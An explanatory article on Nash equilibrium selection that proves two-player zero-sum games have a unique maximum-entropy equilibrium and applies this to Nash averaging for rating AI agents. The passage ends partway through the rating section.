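# Equilibrium selection, and why two-player zero-sum games have a unique maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium

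## What is a Nash equilibrium, and why can a game have several?

Game theory is the study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what other people choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash defined in 1950. A Nash equilibrium consists of one strategy for each player, such that no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road and both keep left are in equilibrium, since either of them would cause a crash by moving over alone. They are also in equilibrium if they both keep right. Many games have several equilibria, and the definition does not favour one over another. Equilibrium selection is the problem of saying which one the players will play, or which one they should.

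The problem does not arise in games between two players with exactly opposed interests, where choosing the most random equilibrium always gives a single answer. Theorists have proposed many rules for other games but agreed on none.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

A finite game has some players, a finite list of actions for each, and a table that assigns every player a payoff for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player, including any concern the player has for others' welfare. The players choose independently, without seeing each other's choices.

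A pure strategy is one available action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. When players mix, each considers the expected payoff, which is the average payoff over all combinations of actions, weighted by the probability of each combination. In a two-player game, suppose the row player chooses action i with probability xᵢ, the column player chooses action j with probability yⱼ, and the row player receives Aᵢⱼ when they choose those actions. The row player's expected payoff is then the sum of xᵢ Aᵢⱼ yⱼ over all i and j. The probabilities can represent actual randomization, or other players' beliefs about someone who simply picks an action (van Damme, 2002, *Strategic Equilibrium*).

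A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponents' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium (from here on, just "equilibrium"), every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their strategies. The theorem does not determine how many more there are.

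The same paper contains a test that makes small games easy to solve by hand. A mixed strategy is a best response only if every action in the mix ties for best, because the strategy's expected payoff is an average of its actions' expected payoffs, and including a worse action would lower that average. We can therefore find a mixed equilibrium by looking for probabilities for each player that make the *other* player indifferent among the actions they mix.

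### Zero-sum games and entropy

In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so when there are two players, one loses whatever the other wins. General-sum games don't have this restriction, and their players may share interests.

Matching pennies is the standard small zero-sum game. Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the row player wins 1 from the column player; if they differ, the column player wins 1 from the row player. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in each of the four cases the loser would rather have shown the other side. Suppose the column player shows heads with probability q. The row player's expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. The row player is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which requires q = 1/2. The same calculation for the column player shows that the row player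 must also show heads with probability 1/2. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to show each side half the time, and each player's expected payoff is 0.

How random a strategy is turns out to matter for selection, and Claude Shannon's entropy is the usual measure. If a strategy gives action a the probability p(a), its entropy is

H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where ln is the natural logarithm and an action with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. A fair coin has entropy −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. An action that a player takes for certain has entropy −1 × ln 1 = 0. Over n actions the highest possible value is ln n, and only equal probabilities reach it. The entropy of an equilibrium is the total over its players, so the equilibrium of matching pennies has entropy 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386.

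### The road game

Two drivers approach each other, and each chooses a side of the road. Each gets 1 if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and 0 otherwise. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both-left is an equilibrium because a driver who switches alone drops from a payoff of 1 to 0, and both-right is one for the same reason. If the other driver keeps left with probability q, a driver expects a payoff of q from keeping left and 1 − q from keeping right. These are equal at q = 1/2, so there is a third equilibrium in which both drivers toss a fair coin. They match half the time, so each expects 1/2. At any other value of q, one side is strictly better, so there are no other equilibria. The two pure equilibria have entropy 0 and the mixed one has entropy 1.386.

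Few people would recommend the mixed equilibrium, which gives both drivers half of what either convention would. Its one merit is that a driver who tosses a fair coin expects 1/2 whatever the other driver does, whereas a driver who commits to a side may get 0. Nash had already worked through a version that gives 1 for a match and −10 for a mismatch. It has the same three equilibria, and both players expect −4.5 at the mixed one. He called the game "unsolvable", in a technical sense explained below.

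### The stag hunt

The second game comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* about hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, while a passing hare tempts each of them away. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) gives payoffs for a version with two hunters. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

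| | Stag | Hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 3. There is a mixed equilibrium as well. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3, so the two are equal when p = 3/4. When both hunters choose stag with probability 3/4, each expects 3, no better than hunting hare for certain, and the probability that one of them hunts stag alone is 3/8. Each strategy has an entropy of about 0.562, so the equilibrium has a total entropy of about 1.125.

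Raising the value of a shared stag from 4 to 6 lowers each hunter's probability of choosing stag in the mixed equilibrium from 3/4 to 1/2, because a more valuable stag makes the partner indifferent at a lower probability. That would be strange as a description of what hunters do. The figure of 3/4 makes more sense as a threshold for beliefs. A hunter who thinks the partner's chance of hunting stag is above 3/4 does best to hunt stag, and one who thinks it is lower does best to take the hare. Skyrms likewise concludes that the rational choice here depends on what each hunter believes about the other.

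The road game's two conventions are equally good, and only custom separates them. But in the stag hunt, one pure equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff and the other is safer, so there is a reason to choose each. Theorists call these reasons payoff dominance and risk dominance.

### The selection problem

When a game has several equilibria, an economist wants to predict what will be played, and a player wants to know what to play.

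Suppose a theory of rational play recommends one strategy to each player, and everyone knows the theory. If those strategies were not an equilibrium, at least one player who believed the theory would do better by departing from it, so the theory would be self-defeating. Nash reasoned this way in 1950, starting from the principle "that a rational prediction should be unique". Van Damme observes that this becomes a problem when a game has more than one equilibrium. The argument shows that good advice must be an equilibrium, but it gives no reason to prefer both-left to both-right, even though it starts by assuming that the answer is unique.

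Even if each player chooses a strategy that belongs to some equilibrium, the resulting pair of strategies may not be an equilibrium. In the road game, if one driver keeps left, as in the both-left equilibrium, and the other keeps right, as in the both-right equilibrium, they collide. In the stag hunt, the same kind of mismatch leaves one hunter with 0 and the other with 3. Nash called a game "solvable" if taking any two equilibria and replacing one player's strategy in the first with that player's strategy from the second always gives another equilibrium. Equilibria with this property are called interchangeable. The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are always interchangeable, unlike those of the road game and the stag hunt.

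Prediction can draw on things that advice from first principles cannot, such as custom and past behaviour. We can predict that British drivers will keep left, even though the payoffs would be the same if they all kept right. Nash gives an early example, a game with two pure equilibria. The row player gets 1 and the column player 2 at the first, the payoffs are reversed at the second, and both players lose if they don't play the same equilibrium. By his definition this game is unsolvable too, but he adds that "empirical tests show a tendency" toward the first equilibrium. He reports no numbers, so the remark is weak evidence, but it shows that he treated the choice between equilibria as something to observe as well as derive.

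Without such observations, a forecaster has little basis for predicting which equilibrium will arise. According to *Discerning Solution Concepts* (2019), a paper on testing theories of play against data, there is "no consensus on which equilibria are more likely to arise", and an economist who wants to assume as little as possible must allow for any mixture of them. In the road game, the theory is then consistent both with drivers who always match and with drivers who collide half the time.

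The alternative is to adopt a rule for choosing among equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) sets out criteria meant to pick one equilibrium as the solution of any game. *General Social Agents* (2025) used a slightly modified version of these criteria to get a single benchmark prediction for each of 1,500 two-player games, and the procedure produced one for 1,487 of them. About nine in ten of those games (1,354) had several symmetric equilibria, in which both players use the same strategy, so the prediction depended on the selection rule as well as on Nash's definition. The rule chose a payoff-dominant equilibrium in 328 of these games and a risk-dominant one in 1,026.

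### How many equilibria do games have?

Matching pennies has one equilibrium, and the road game and the stag hunt have three each. Like these games, almost all finite games have a finite and odd number of equilibria. Robert Wilson showed this in 1971, and Harsanyi (1973) proved it in a different way in *Oddness of the number of equilibrium points*. The exceptions form a closed set of measure zero, so a game with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being an exception.

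Exceptions are easy to build but fragile. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each gets 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B, since a player who switches alone from B still gets 0. There are no others. Any change to the payoff when both choose B, however small, changes the number of equilibria. If that payoff rises above 0, the game becomes a lopsided road game with three equilibria. If it falls below 0, A is better than B whatever the other player does, and one equilibrium remains.

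Van Damme cites a 1993 result of Gul and colleagues that a generic game (one outside the exceptional set) with k ≥ 1 pure equilibria has at least 2k − 1 equilibria in all. A generic game with two pure equilibria therefore has at least one mixed equilibrium too, as in both games above.

The number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Suppose the road has n lanes instead of two sides, and both drivers get 1 if they choose the same lane and 0 otherwise. For any non-empty set of lanes, it is an equilibrium for both drivers to choose uniformly at random from that set, because each lane in the set gives the same expected payoff and each lane outside it gives 0. There are 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so three lanes give 7 equilibria and ten lanes give 1,023.

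Quint and Shubik conjectured in the 1990s that a generic two-player game with n actions per player has at most 2ⁿ − 1 Nash equilibria. Bernhard von Stengel refuted this in 1999 with a game that has six actions per player and 75 equilibria, more than the conjectured maximum of 63, and with a family of games in which the number grows roughly as 2.414ⁿ. The conjecture does hold for games with up to five actions per player. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2024), in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, settled the last open case by proving that the maximum with five actions each is 31.

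These are extremes, and a typical game may look different. When payoffs are independent random draws from a continuous distribution, the distribution of the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the number of players or actions grows, a result that *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) credits to Rinott and Scarsini. So about 37% of large random games have no pure equilibrium, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. McLennan and Berg showed in 2005 that, under certain assumptions about how the payoffs are drawn, the expected number of equilibria in a random two-player game, including mixed ones, grows exponentially with the number of actions. A minority of games with very many equilibria could account for much of that average.

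Von Stengel's record-breaking games are unlikely to turn up in practice. Their payoffs need very high precision to keep the structure that produces so many equilibria, a property that Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026) call "numerical brittleness" in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*. In the game of the road with n lanes, by contrast, small enough changes to the payoffs shift the equilibrium probabilities only a little, and all 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria survive.

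## Why does a two-player zero-sum game have exactly one maximum-entropy equilibrium?

The road with n lanes has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria because both drivers want the same thing and can get it in many ways. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' interests are exactly opposed. Such a game has either one equilibrium or infinitely many, each player's expected payoff is the same in all of them, and exactly one has the greatest entropy.

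A variant of matching pennies illustrates each of the proof's four steps. In this variant, the column player can show heads, show tails or pass, and neither player pays anything after a pass. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player's are their negatives.

| | Heads | Tails | Pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

### The game has one value

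Suppose the row player has to announce a mixed strategy x before the column player chooses. The column player will reply with whichever column is worst for the row player, so the row player should expect the smallest of the sums Σᵢ xᵢAᵢⱼ, one for each column j. The best result the row player can secure under this handicap is

u = maxₓ minⱼ Σᵢ xᵢAᵢⱼ.

If the column player has to announce first instead, the row player picks the best row in reply, and the least that the column player can concede is

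v = min_y maxᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼyⱼ.

Announcing first is never an advantage, so u is at most v. To check this, let the row player use the strategy that secures u and the column player the one that concedes at most v. The resulting payoff is at least u and at most v.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that u and v are always equal. This is the minimax theorem, and the common number is called the value of the game. Nash's later theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium gives a short proof. Let w be the row player's expected payoff in any equilibrium. The column player cannot push the payoff below w by switching strategies, so the row player's strategy guarantees a payoff of at least w, and u is at least w. The row player cannot raise the payoff above w by switching, so the column player's strategy keeps the payoff at or below w, and v is at most w. Since u is at most v, all three are equal.

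Textbooks usually take another route, through linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022), the row player looks for the largest u such that some strategy x earns at least u against every column. The column player looks for the smallest v such that some strategy y concedes at most v to every row. These two linear programs are duals, so each has one constraint for every variable of the other. By the strong duality theorem, a program and its dual have the same optimal value if each has at least one solution that satisfies its constraints, and here both do.

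In the game with a pass, a row player who shows heads with probability p expects 2p − 1 against heads, 1 − 2p against tails and 0 against a pass. The smallest of these is −|2p − 1|, which is negative unless p = 1/2. The row player can therefore guarantee 0 by choosing p = 1/2, and the column player can hold the row player to 0 by passing every time, so the value is 0.

### The equilibria are the pairs of optimal strategies

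The row player's strategy is optimal if it earns at least the game's value v against every column, and the column player's strategy is optimal if it concedes at most v to every row. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when both are optimal.

The argument above showed that the equilibrium payoff w equals v, so each player's equilibrium strategy is optimal, meaning that it secures the value. Conversely, any pair of optimal strategies x and y is an equilibrium. Strategy x guarantees the row player at least v, and y limits the row player to at most v, so the payoff when both are played is exactly v. The row player cannot gain by switching because no strategy earns more than v against y, and the column player cannot gain because x earns at least v against every strategy.

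Whether a strategy x is optimal depends only on x and the payoff table, so any optimal strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy of the other. The equilibria are therefore interchangeable. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lecture notes, also concludes that each player receives the same expected payoff in every equilibrium.

Having several equilibria therefore does no harm in play. Unlike the drivers on the road, a player in a zero-sum game doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the opponent has in mind. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) observes that it doesn't matter which optimal strategy the player follows. All of them guarantee the same minimum expected payoff, though some may earn more than others against an opponent who makes mistakes.

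In the game with a pass, the row player's only optimal strategy is to show each side half the time. Suppose the column player shows heads with probability a and tails with probability b. The row player then expects a − b from heads and b − a from tails, so the column player avoids an expected loss only if a = b. The column player's optimal strategies are therefore (t, t, 1 − 2t) for any t from 0 to 1/2. At t = 0 the column player always passes, and at t = 1/2 the column player never passes and plays as in ordinary matching pennies. Even if the column player always passes, the row player must still show each side half the time, because the column player would stop passing if the row player favoured one side.

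### Optimal strategies form a convex set

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its points. A disc is convex and a ring is not. The row player's optimal strategies are the lists of numbers x that satisfy these conditions:

- xᵢ ≥ 0 for every row i, and the xᵢ add up to 1
- Σᵢ xᵢAᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j.

These conditions are all linear, so any weighted average of two strategies that satisfy them also satisfies them. For example, if x and x′ both earn at least v against column j, a weighted average of them earns the same weighted average of the two amounts, which is also at least v. The optimal strategies therefore form a convex set. The set is bounded because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and it is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, because the conditions allow equality. The column player's optimal strategies also form a convex, closed and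 bounded set.

Every pairing of the two players' optimal strategies is an equilibrium, so the set of equilibria is the product of the players' sets of optimal strategies, as Moon (2026) notes in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*. Both of those sets are convex, so their product is too. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are equilibria, then the average of x and x′ paired with the average of y and y′ is also an equilibrium. A zero-sum game with more than one equilibrium therefore has infinitely many, because every point on the line segment between two equilibria is an equilibrium, whereas the road game and the stag hunt have exactly three.

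### Entropy has only one maximum on such a set

An action with probability p contributes f(p) = −p ln p to a strategy's entropy. The second derivative of f is −1/p, which is negative, so f is strictly concave, meaning that its value midway between two different probabilities is greater than the average of its values at those probabilities. A strategy's entropy is the sum of f over its actions, so the entropy of the average of two different strategies is greater than the average of their entropies. For example, the strategy (1/2, 1/2, 0) has entropy 0.693 and (0, 0, 1) has entropy 0, for an average of 0.347. The strategy halfway between them, (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), has entropy 1.040.

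A continuous function reaches a maximum on a closed and bounded set, so at least one equilibrium has the greatest total entropy, M. Suppose two different equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′), both have total entropy M. The pair halfway between them is also an equilibrium by the previous step. If a player's strategies differ between the two equilibria, the halfway strategy has strictly more entropy than the average of the two. If they are the same, the player's entropy doesn't change. At least one player's strategies differ, so the halfway equilibrium has total entropy above M. This contradicts M being the greatest, so there is exactly one maximum-entropy equilibrium.

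In the game with a pass, the entropy of (t, t, 1 − 2t) is −2t ln t − (1 − 2t) ln(1 − 2t). Its derivative is 2 ln((1 − 2t)/t), which is zero when 1 − 2t = t, so the entropy is highest at t = 1/3. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, the row player tosses a fair coin and the column player chooses heads, tails and pass with equal probability. The total entropy is ln 2 + ln 3 ≈ 1.792, compared with 0.693 if the column player always passes and 1.386 if they never do.

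### Symmetric games

A special case of this result is known in artificial intelligence. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) rates AI agents from a table of their results against each other. It treats the table as the payoff matrix A of a zero-sum game in which each of two players picks an agent. If agent i beats agent j by some margin, then j loses to i by the same margin, so Aᵢⱼ = −Aⱼᵢ, which means the matrix is antisymmetric. Proposition 4 of the paper is that every such game has a unique symmetric equilibrium (p\*, p\*) with greater entropy than any other equilibrium.

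Uniqueness follows from the four steps above, and antisymmetry adds that both players get the same strategy. The two players have the same actions and face the same payoffs. The value of the game is 0 because a player can copy any strategy of the opponent, and a strategy's expected payoff against itself is 0, since the terms for "i against j" and "j against i" cancel. A row player's strategy p is therefore optimal exactly when Σᵢ pᵢAᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every j. Replacing each Aᵢⱼ by −Aⱼᵢ in the column player's condition gives the same inequalities, so both players have the same set of optimal strategies and the same entropy maximum on that set. Balduzzi and colleagues reach this conclusion by swapping the players' strategies. If (p, q) is an equilibrium of such a game, so is (q, p), which has the same total entropy. If p and q differed at the maximum, there would be two maxima, contradicting uniqueness.

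Consider three agents. A and B draw with each other, A beats C by 2, and B beats C by 1.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Any mixture of A and B is optimal, but no strategy that uses C is optimal. There are many asymmetric equilibria, such as one player picking A and the other picking B. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, both players choose A and B with equal probability.

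Uniqueness does not depend on the proposition's restriction to antisymmetric matrices. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) prove the same result as a lemma. They use convexity and interchangeability to show that any two-player zero-sum game has exactly one maximum-entropy equilibrium, and use symmetry only to show that both players' strategies are the same. They also show that the entropy of the joint distribution over pairs of actions equals the sum of the two players' entropies, so maximizing either one gives the same equilibrium.

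A game in which one player chooses an agent and the other chooses a task to test it on is asymmetric. Balduzzi and colleagues made such games symmetric by having each player choose both an agent and a task. Each player's agent then faces the other player's task, and a player's payoff is their own agent's score minus the other agent's score. Lanctot and colleagues showed that this step is unnecessary, because the larger game splits into two copies of the original with the roles swapped. Its maximum-entropy equilibrium therefore uses the original game's maximum-entropy equilibrium in both copies.

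### Why entropy and not some other measure?

The proof uses only two properties of entropy, continuity and strict concavity. Any other function with these properties also has a single maximum on the set of equilibria, as Lanctot and colleagues point out. One example is the negative of the sum of the squared probabilities. Like entropy, it is greatest when the probabilities are equal, and in the game with a pass its maximum is also at t = 1/3.

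The two measures can also disagree. Suppose the row player's payoffs are as follows.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Up** | 2 | −3 | −18 |
| **Down** | −2 | 3 | 18 |

The second row is the first with its signs reversed, so the value is 0 and the row player must choose each row half the time. The column player's strategy (a, b, c) is optimal when 2a = 3b + 18c, which holds for (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0.9, 0, 0.1) and every point on the line between them. Minimizing the sum of squares gives (0.6, 0.4, 0), which never uses the third action. Maximizing entropy gives approximately (0.676, 0.298, 0.025). Both rules select a unique strategy, so the uniqueness theorem is not a reason to prefer either one.

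Choosing entropy therefore needs its own justification. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that the maximum-entropy equilibrium is "maximally indifferent" between agents with the same empirical performance. If the payoffs give no reason to favour one of several equally good actions, a rule that favours one anyway adds something that was not in the data. This is a good reason to spread probability evenly over identical actions, but not a reason to use entropy in particular, because minimising the sum of squared probabilities does the same.

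The maximum-entropy equilibrium uses every action that appears in any equilibrium, a property that the sum of squares does not guarantee. Suppose that a player's maximum-entropy strategy x\* never uses some action k, but another optimal strategy x′ does. Shifting a small share ε of the probability from x\* to x′ gives another optimal strategy, because the set of optimal strategies is convex. Action k now has probability εx′ₖ and contributes −εx′ₖ ln(εx′ₖ) to the entropy, which for small ε is roughly x′ₖ times ε ln(1/ε). The contributions of the actions that x\* already used change only by amounts proportional to ε. Since ln(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks, the gain is larger than any loss once ε is small enough. The new strategy then has higher entropy than x\*, which contradicts the assumption that x\* has the maximum.

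Even tiny shifts have a large effect. If the column player in the game with a pass starts from (1/2, 1/2, 0) and moves one per cent of the probability to passing, the entropy rises from 0.693 to 0.742, and nearly all of the increase comes from the new action.

Each player has an optimal strategy that uses every action found in any of that player's optimal strategies. Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust (1949) showed this in *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games* by taking one optimal strategy for each such action and averaging them. The maximum-entropy optimal strategy always uses all of these actions. A theorem by Raghavan, quoted by Brandl (2016) in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, identifies them without finding all of the player's own optimal strategies. If an action earns the value of the game against every optimal strategy of the opponent, then some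 optimal strategy uses it. The converse follows from the indifference condition for mixed equilibria. So the maximum-entropy strategy gives positive probability to exactly those actions that earn the value of the game against every optimal strategy of the opponent.

Entropy is also connected to players making small random errors. This connection comes up again in the discussion of errors shrinking to zero.

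### Weakly dominated actions

Including every action that appears in any equilibrium is not always desirable. An action is weakly dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. In the following game, the top row weakly dominates the bottom row.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 |

The column player's only optimal strategy is left, because playing right with any probability would let the row player earn more than 0. Against left, both rows earn 0, so every strategy of the row player is optimal. The one with the greatest entropy is (1/2, 1/2), which puts half the weight on an action that has no advantage over the other.

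If the column player is certain to play left, this doesn't lower the row player's payoff. But if the column player plays right by mistake one time in ten, the top row earns 0.1 on average and the maximum-entropy strategy earns 0.05. A player who thinks mistakes are possible should choose the top row. In the three-agent game above, A likewise does at least as well as B against every opponent and better against C, yet the two agents get equal weight.

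This is a serious objection to the maximum-entropy equilibrium as advice to a player, and it weakens the argument from indifference. Indifference is reasonable between actions that are alike in every way that matters, but the top and bottom rows are alike only against an opponent who never errs. A selection rule should take errors into account even though the definition of equilibrium does not, because the purpose of such a rule is to supply reasons that the definition leaves out. That one action is never worse than another and sometimes better is about as uncontroversial as such reasons get.

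The objection applies only to weak domination. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative is better against every opposing action. Such an action is never a best response, so it appears in no equilibrium.

### How often does the choice arise?

Most zero-sum games have a single equilibrium, which is therefore also the maximum-entropy equilibrium. Shapley and colleagues proved in a 1949 paper, published in 1950, that the games with a unique equilibrium form an open and dense set. Open means that if a game has a unique equilibrium, so does every game with nearly the same payoffs. Dense means that arbitrarily small changes to the payoffs can turn any game with several equilibria into a game with only one.

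The proof establishes slightly more than this. If either player has two optimal strategies, then at least one of a finite list of determinants, each built from some of the payoffs and a row of ones, has to be zero. Each determinant is a polynomial in the payoffs, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. A game whose payoffs are independent draws from a continuous distribution therefore has a unique equilibrium with probability 1. Later authors treat this as a standard fact, among them Viossat (2009), in *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?*

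Brandl points out that Wilson's theorem, which says that almost all finite games have a finite and odd number of equilibria, does not imply that almost all zero-sum games have a unique equilibrium. A zero-sum game with finitely many equilibria must have exactly one, because its set of equilibria is convex. But zero-sum games have measure zero among all two-player games, so every one of them could be among the exceptions that Wilson's theorem permits.

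For symmetric games, Brandl also works out which actions the unique equilibrium uses. Suppose there are n actions and the payoffs are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. For each set with an odd number of actions, the probability that the equilibrium uses exactly the actions in that set is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The equilibrium never uses an even number of actions. With three actions, each has a 1/4 probability of beating the other two and being the only one used. The remaining 1/4 is the probability of a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which the players mix all three.

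Multiple equilibria arise from exact ties. The game with a pass has many because passing yields exactly 0, the value of ordinary matching pennies. If the column player lost 0.1 by passing, they would never pass, and the equilibrium would be unique. If they instead gained 0.1 by passing, they would always pass, and the row player would have a choice. Showing heads with any probability from 0.45 to 0.55 would keep the column player from doing better than passing. Moon uses this method to construct games with many equilibria, adding a column that pays the row player the same amount in every row, with that amount smaller than the value of the original game.

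This example also shows why both players must have a unique optimal strategy for uniqueness to be stable. When a pass yields exactly 0, the row player's only optimal strategy is to flip a fair coin. When a pass earns the column player any positive amount, however small, the row player has an interval of optimal strategies. Viossat notes that the set of zero-sum games in which a particular player has a unique optimal strategy is not open, and Shapley and colleagues make the same remark in their proof.

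Ties are much more common in practice than with randomly drawn payoffs, because real payoffs are often whole numbers, rounded scores, or wins, draws and losses. Adding a clone, an action with the same payoffs as an existing one, also creates a tie whenever the equilibrium uses the original. Tables of results for AI agents can contain near-copies of the same agent, and Balduzzi and colleagues needed the rule for such tables. But whole-number payoffs don't guarantee ties. Brandl cites a 1997 result of Laffond and colleagues that a symmetric zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium if all the payoffs between different actions are odd integers.

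Having several equilibria can matter for computation even though it is harmless in play. *Meta-Learning in Games* (Harris, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2023) studies how to solve a series of similar zero-sum games faster by starting each one from the equilibria of the earlier ones. Its guarantee depends on how close together the equilibria of the different games are. When games have several equilibria, a guarantee based on the worst choice among them can make the games look less similar than they are, so the paper adds a version based on the most favourable choice.

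The maximum-entropy equilibrium is sensitive to small changes in payoffs because it relies on exact ties. If a pass earns the column player 0.5, the row player may show heads with any probability from 0.25 to 0.75, and the maximum-entropy choice is 0.5. If a pass instead earns 0.49 when the row player shows heads and 0.5 when the row player shows tails, the tie disappears, and the row player's only optimal strategy is to show heads with probability 0.746. Lowering the payoff against tails instead makes that probability 0.254. A change of 0.01 in one payoff therefore moves the maximum-entropy probability by about 0.25 in one direction or the other. The value of the game barely changes, and showing heads with probability 0.5 still secures a payoff within 0.003 of it. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can jump in this way, and they claim continuity only for the payoffs that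 a strategy secures.

### Computing the maximum-entropy equilibrium

The proof gives a two-stage method for computing the equilibrium. First, we solve the row player's linear program to find the value v. Then we use this v in the linear conditions that define an optimal strategy, maximize the entropy of x subject to those conditions, and do the same for y. Each of these problems is a convex program, meaning that it maximizes a concave function over a convex set. Every local maximum is therefore a global one, so an algorithm that keeps climbing will approach the right answer. Both stages are practical for large games, since the time to solve a linear program grows only polynomially with its size.

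The first stage alone finds an equilibrium, but when there are several, it usually isn't the maximum-entropy one. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, stops at a corner of the set of solutions. In the game with a pass, the corners are "always pass" and "never pass", and the maximum-entropy strategy is a mix of the two. Balduzzi and colleagues stopped after the first stage in their experiment on Atari games. They found an equilibrium with a linear programming solver and cited an algorithm that should be able to find the maximum-entropy one.

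The second stage can also produce irrational probabilities, whereas a linear program with whole-number payoffs has a solution in fractions. Suppose the players in the game with a pass double the stakes whenever the column player shows heads. The column player's optimal strategies become (t, 2t, 1 − 3t), and the entropy is greatest at t = 1/(3 + ∛4) ≈ 0.218, which is irrational. A computer can only approximate this value, though to any precision we like.

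If rounding makes the computed value of v even slightly too high, no strategy meets the conditions of the second stage. The usual remedy is to relax the conditions by a small tolerance, so that a strategy qualifies if it secures nearly v. The tolerance then determines which near-ties count as ties. In the example in which a pass earns 0.49 or 0.5, a tolerance of 0.003 brings the fair coin back into the set, and the computed answer changes from 0.746 to 0.5. The uniqueness theorem does not specify how close two payoffs must be to count as equal, so anyone who computes a maximum-entropy equilibrium from measured data has to decide.

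## How did Balduzzi and colleagues use this equilibrium to rate agents?

Elo ratings, the usual way to rank game-playing programs, change when somebody enters the same agent twice. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a method called Nash averaging to fix this problem.

Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess. Each player i has a rating rᵢ, and the predicted probability that i beats j is 1/(1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)), so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. The ratings settle when every player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number.

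Suppose agent A beats B in 90% of their matches, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. All three win equally often overall, so each has an Elo rating of 0. Adding a second copy of C gives A another opponent that it usually loses to and B another that it usually beats. Balduzzi and colleagues give the new ratings as −63 for A, +63 for B and 0 for both copies of C. Solving the condition in the previous paragraph gives about −72 and +72, so the printed figures seem slightly too small. With a gap of 144 points, Elo predicts that B will beat A about 70% of the time, although A still wins 90% of their matches.

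Such circles occur among real programs. In one set of Go results, a version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network 70% of the time. The policy version beat Zen in essentially every match, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Copies of an agent also distort Elo ratings when there is no circle. Lanctot and colleagues consider three agents in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. Elo predicts that A will beat C 78% of the time, but this falls to a little over 60% when the pool contains ten copies of B.

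Averages over tasks have the same weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate it with three agents and three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 |
| **B** | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| **C** | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 |

Adding a near-copy of the third task, with scores of 77, 84 and 98, changes the averages to 83.75, 84.75 and 87.5. C moves from last place to first, although the new task adds almost no information about the agents.

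Ratings of language models have this problem too. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, calculates Elo ratings from people's preferences between two models' answers. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deviation Ratings* that anyone can raise a model's rating by submitting many similar prompts that suit it. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that Elo ratings became steadily more skewed as redundant prompts accumulated.

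### From match results to ratings

Nash averaging starts from a table of win probabilities, in which pᵢⱼ is the share of matches that agent i wins against agent j. It replaces each probability with its log-odds,

Aᵢⱼ = ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)).

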